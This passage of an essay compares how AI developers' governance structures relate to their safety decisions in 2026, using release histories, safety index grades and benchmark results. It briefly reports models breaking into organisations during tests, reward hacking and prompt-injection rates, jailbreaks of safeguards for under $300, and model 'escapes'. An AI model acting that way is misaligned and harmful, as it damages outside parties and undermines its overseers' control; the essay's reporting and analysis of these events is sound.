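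Anthropic held its most capable model back from general sale until June, when it released a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5. Within days, the US government restricted access to it on national security grounds, and it lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). For part of the summer, officials were deciding who could use the leading models, regardless of the companies' governance structures.

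In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. According to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. OpenAI's August pause came at about the same time and for a similar reason.

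The trust's appointees had a majority on Anthropic's board only from 14 April until May. The policy rewrite, the refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the limited release all came before that period, and the August pause came after it. The trustees may have had influence throughout, but their directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board on any of these four decisions, which makes it hard to credit or blame the trust for them.

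### Meta, Google and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He cited the delay while arguing that the industry didn't need to slow down together. No stockholder could have stopped him, so the delay fits the argument that a founder with a voting majority can be patient. It also shows how much depends on him, since the Future of Life Institute says Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over releases.

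Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave access only to selected users. By then, labs commonly released powerful models in stages, whether or not they had a mission guardian. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against the wishes of its executives. Google may make good decisions without such a body, but outsiders can't tell who would object if its executives made a poor decision.

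The record at xAI is much worse. Its Grok model reportedly produced sexual images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years and has enough votes to delay any model, but his views and control have not produced the caution that supporters of founder control might expect.

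Behaviour among companies without a guardian ranges from Google's to xAI's. Under an ordinary structure, it seems to depend on the people in charge and on how much a scandal would hurt their other businesses. Google sells advertising and office software to most of the world's large companies, so it has a reputation to protect.

### Outside ratings

The *AI Safety Index* assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

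The institute counts legal structure as one of four indicators in its governance and accountability area, so a company can get a higher grade simply for having a mission guardian. The last column of the table leaves out that area and averages the published letter grades for the other five.

| Developer | Form | Overall | Governance | Other five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ (2.66) | B | 2.5 |
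| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C (2.28) | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | C (2.01) | C– | 2.0 |
| Meta | Founder-controlled | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | For-profit | D– (0.88) | F | 0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit | D– (0.87) | D– | 0.7 |
| xAI | Founder-controlled | F (0.65) | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | For-profit | F (0.47) | F | 0.3 |
| Mistral | For-profit | F (0.33) | F | 0.1 |

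Anthropic and OpenAI still rank highest when the governance grade is excluded, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears. Google DeepMind is much closer to OpenAI than to Meta. Even the leaders did badly on what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Mission guardians exist to address this area, yet Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D.

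The grades partly measure how much a company publishes, so a developer that took good precautions in private would score badly. The institute could not verify most of the companies' claims. Mistral told AFP that the index didn't suit its approach, which is to release models that anyone can download and modify. The evidence also predates the July attack on Hugging Face, which might have lowered OpenAI's grade.

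Tests of the models themselves do not depend on what companies disclose. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured only how hard it was to make a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. The results match the companies' legal forms exactly, but the comparison covers only four models.

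A broader set of tests gives more mixed results. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the startup Gray Swan launched in December. One benchmark measured reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another tested prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model is reading.

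| Test | Best result | Some other results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1%; Grok 4.7, 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5%; Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places for reward hacking, but Google came first for prompt injection, with Anthropic close behind. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's faster, cheaper models, so comparing it with OpenAI's flagship is a little unfair. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, but a rating that puts OpenAI first would be more convincing if it came from another organization.

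### Why so few companies can't show cause

The two companies with mission guardians rank first and second among the nine in the index. A random ranking would have a 1 in 36 chance of putting them there, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But causes other than the guardians could produce the same ranking.

The most obvious alternative explanation is the founders. Those who worried about AI from the start were more likely to hire safety researchers and to create an unusual structure. They might have run a careful company under any charter. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies share ideas, early staff and habits, and are closer to one observation than two.

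Resources could also matter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable models and large research budgets, so they find dangerous abilities earlier and can afford to test for them. A smaller developer may not yet have had a reason to restrict a model. Governments also watch the leading developers more closely, as they showed when they limited access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

Comparing each company with its own past removes some of these differences, but few of the changes in structure allow a clear before-and-after comparison. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, while its models' capabilities were increasing rapidly. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024, when it was a year old and had little record to compare. Anthropic's trust held its first majority for a few weeks.

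A better test would be a decision on which the guardian and the managers openly disagreed. The only well-documented example is the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023, and the directors' reasons were mostly about his honesty rather than a particular model. For other decisions, researchers would need private records showing what managers proposed and what they did after hearing from the committee or the trustees.

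### Do investors avoid public benefit corporations?

Studies of other industries cover far more companies. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) found in *The Future or Fancy?* that almost 300 PBCs raised roughly $2.5 billion in venture investment between 2013 and 2019, the form's first years in Delaware. The investors included well-known conventional venture firms as well as funds with social aims. The investments tended to be early and fairly small.

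This is good evidence that PBC status doesn't put off every ordinary investor, but it doesn't show that the status never hurts fundraising. The study covers only companies that raised money, and some founders may have failed to raise any, or accepted a lower price, because their company was a PBC. Others may have chosen the status because their customers liked it, in which case it could have helped them.

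The study is weaker evidence about AI labs. The companies it covers raised an average of about $8 million each, while Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, more than 50 times their combined total. Investors in those companies could also keep the usual board seats and vetoes. An investor who accepts a PBC's duty to balance interests, which stockholders can later vote to remove, gives up much less than one who lets a trust choose most of the directors.

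### Companies owned by foundations

The closest precedent for the OpenAI Foundation is probably in Denmark, where foundations control several of the country's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These "industrial foundations" have no owners. Typically a founder gave them the company's shares, with instructions to keep the business going and spend some of its profits on good causes.

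*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, found that Danish companies owned by foundations changed their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other owners. Earlier research had found them about as profitable as conventional companies. Economic theory suggests that such companies should do badly, because nobody in charge gets rich if they do well, but these findings don't support that.

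Foundation-owned companies survive longer partly because of selection, since founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already successful. A foundation instructed to preserve the company will also rarely sell it to a competitor, and many studies would count such a sale as the end of the company.

A second study bears more directly on OpenAI. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared 113 Danish companies owned by foundations, using data from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company the foundation owned, and found that companies with more separation performed better. They suggest that distance lets the foundation's board judge managers much as an outside owner would, instead of becoming part of the management.

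The OpenAI Foundation is near the opposite end of that scale, since nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The finding is a correlation and concerns profit, but the mechanism should apply to safety too, because directors who approved a training schedule on one board are poorly placed to question it on the other. None of Anthropic's trustees sit on the company's board, so they have the distance that the study linked to better financial results, though they also have less information about the business.

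Other parts of the Danish evidence apply less well to AI labs. Danish foundations usually hold most of the votes and often a large share of the equity, while the OpenAI Foundation owns less than a quarter of OpenAI Group. A brewer can grow from its own profits for a century, but an AI lab that avoided outside money would fall behind within a year. Longevity also doesn't show that a lab is safe, since it could survive for a century after causing a disaster that killed many people. The studies still show that a company controlled by people with no profit stake can be run competently for a long time, which some critics of mission guardians doubt.

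### Capital, speed and a guardian's mistakes

Anthropic's fundraising suggests that a company with a mission guardian can still raise plenty of capital. Mowshowitz pointed out that at the end of June 2026 it still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. OpenAI's investors objected strongly to a cap on their profits, but kept investing after the nonprofit retained its power over the board. Investors seem to mind losing profits more than losing votes, at least while the company is growing quickly. That could change after a guardian makes a decision that costs them a lot of money, which neither company's guardian has yet done in 2026.

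There is also little sign that guardians have slowed these companies. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 by mid-November, and OpenAI replaced its shelved model within weeks of the planned date. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture. If that is true, most safety decisions will also be good for business, and the trust will seldom have anything to contribute, because it matters only when the two conflict.

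The Pentagon dispute shows a problem of accountability that good intentions don't solve. Anthropic's managers refused an elected government's terms, and people who oppose autonomous weapons will be glad they did. But the public didn't elect those managers or the trustees behind them, and a different group of seven founders could have used the same freedom to accept any terms.

A guardian can err by stopping a safe model or by letting a dangerous one through. The earlier example of a three-month delay shows how it might weigh these errors. The delay cost $2 billion, and the extra tests were worth $4.4 billion if they cut the risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the guardian isn't sure the tests would reduce the risk at all, it should order the delay when it thinks the chance that they would is above about 45%, because 45% of $4.4 billion is about $2 billion. A 60% chance would therefore justify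 the delay, even though four in ten such delays would turn out to be unnecessary.

A careful guardian should be expected to make some decisions that later look wrong. If a guardian never orders a delay that managers oppose, the managers may already be cautious, or the guardian may be persuading them in private. Its members may also lack the information or the courage to act, particularly after three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within days.

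Outsiders can't yet distinguish between these explanations. Kolter testified that nobody resisted his committee's requests, which could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee asks only for what managers will accept. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee delayed a model, what it required and what staff told it about earlier escapes. Anthropic could publish the same about the trustees' advice. A short annual list of each body's disagreements with management, with sensitive details removed, would reveal more about whether these bodies work than the companies' charters do.
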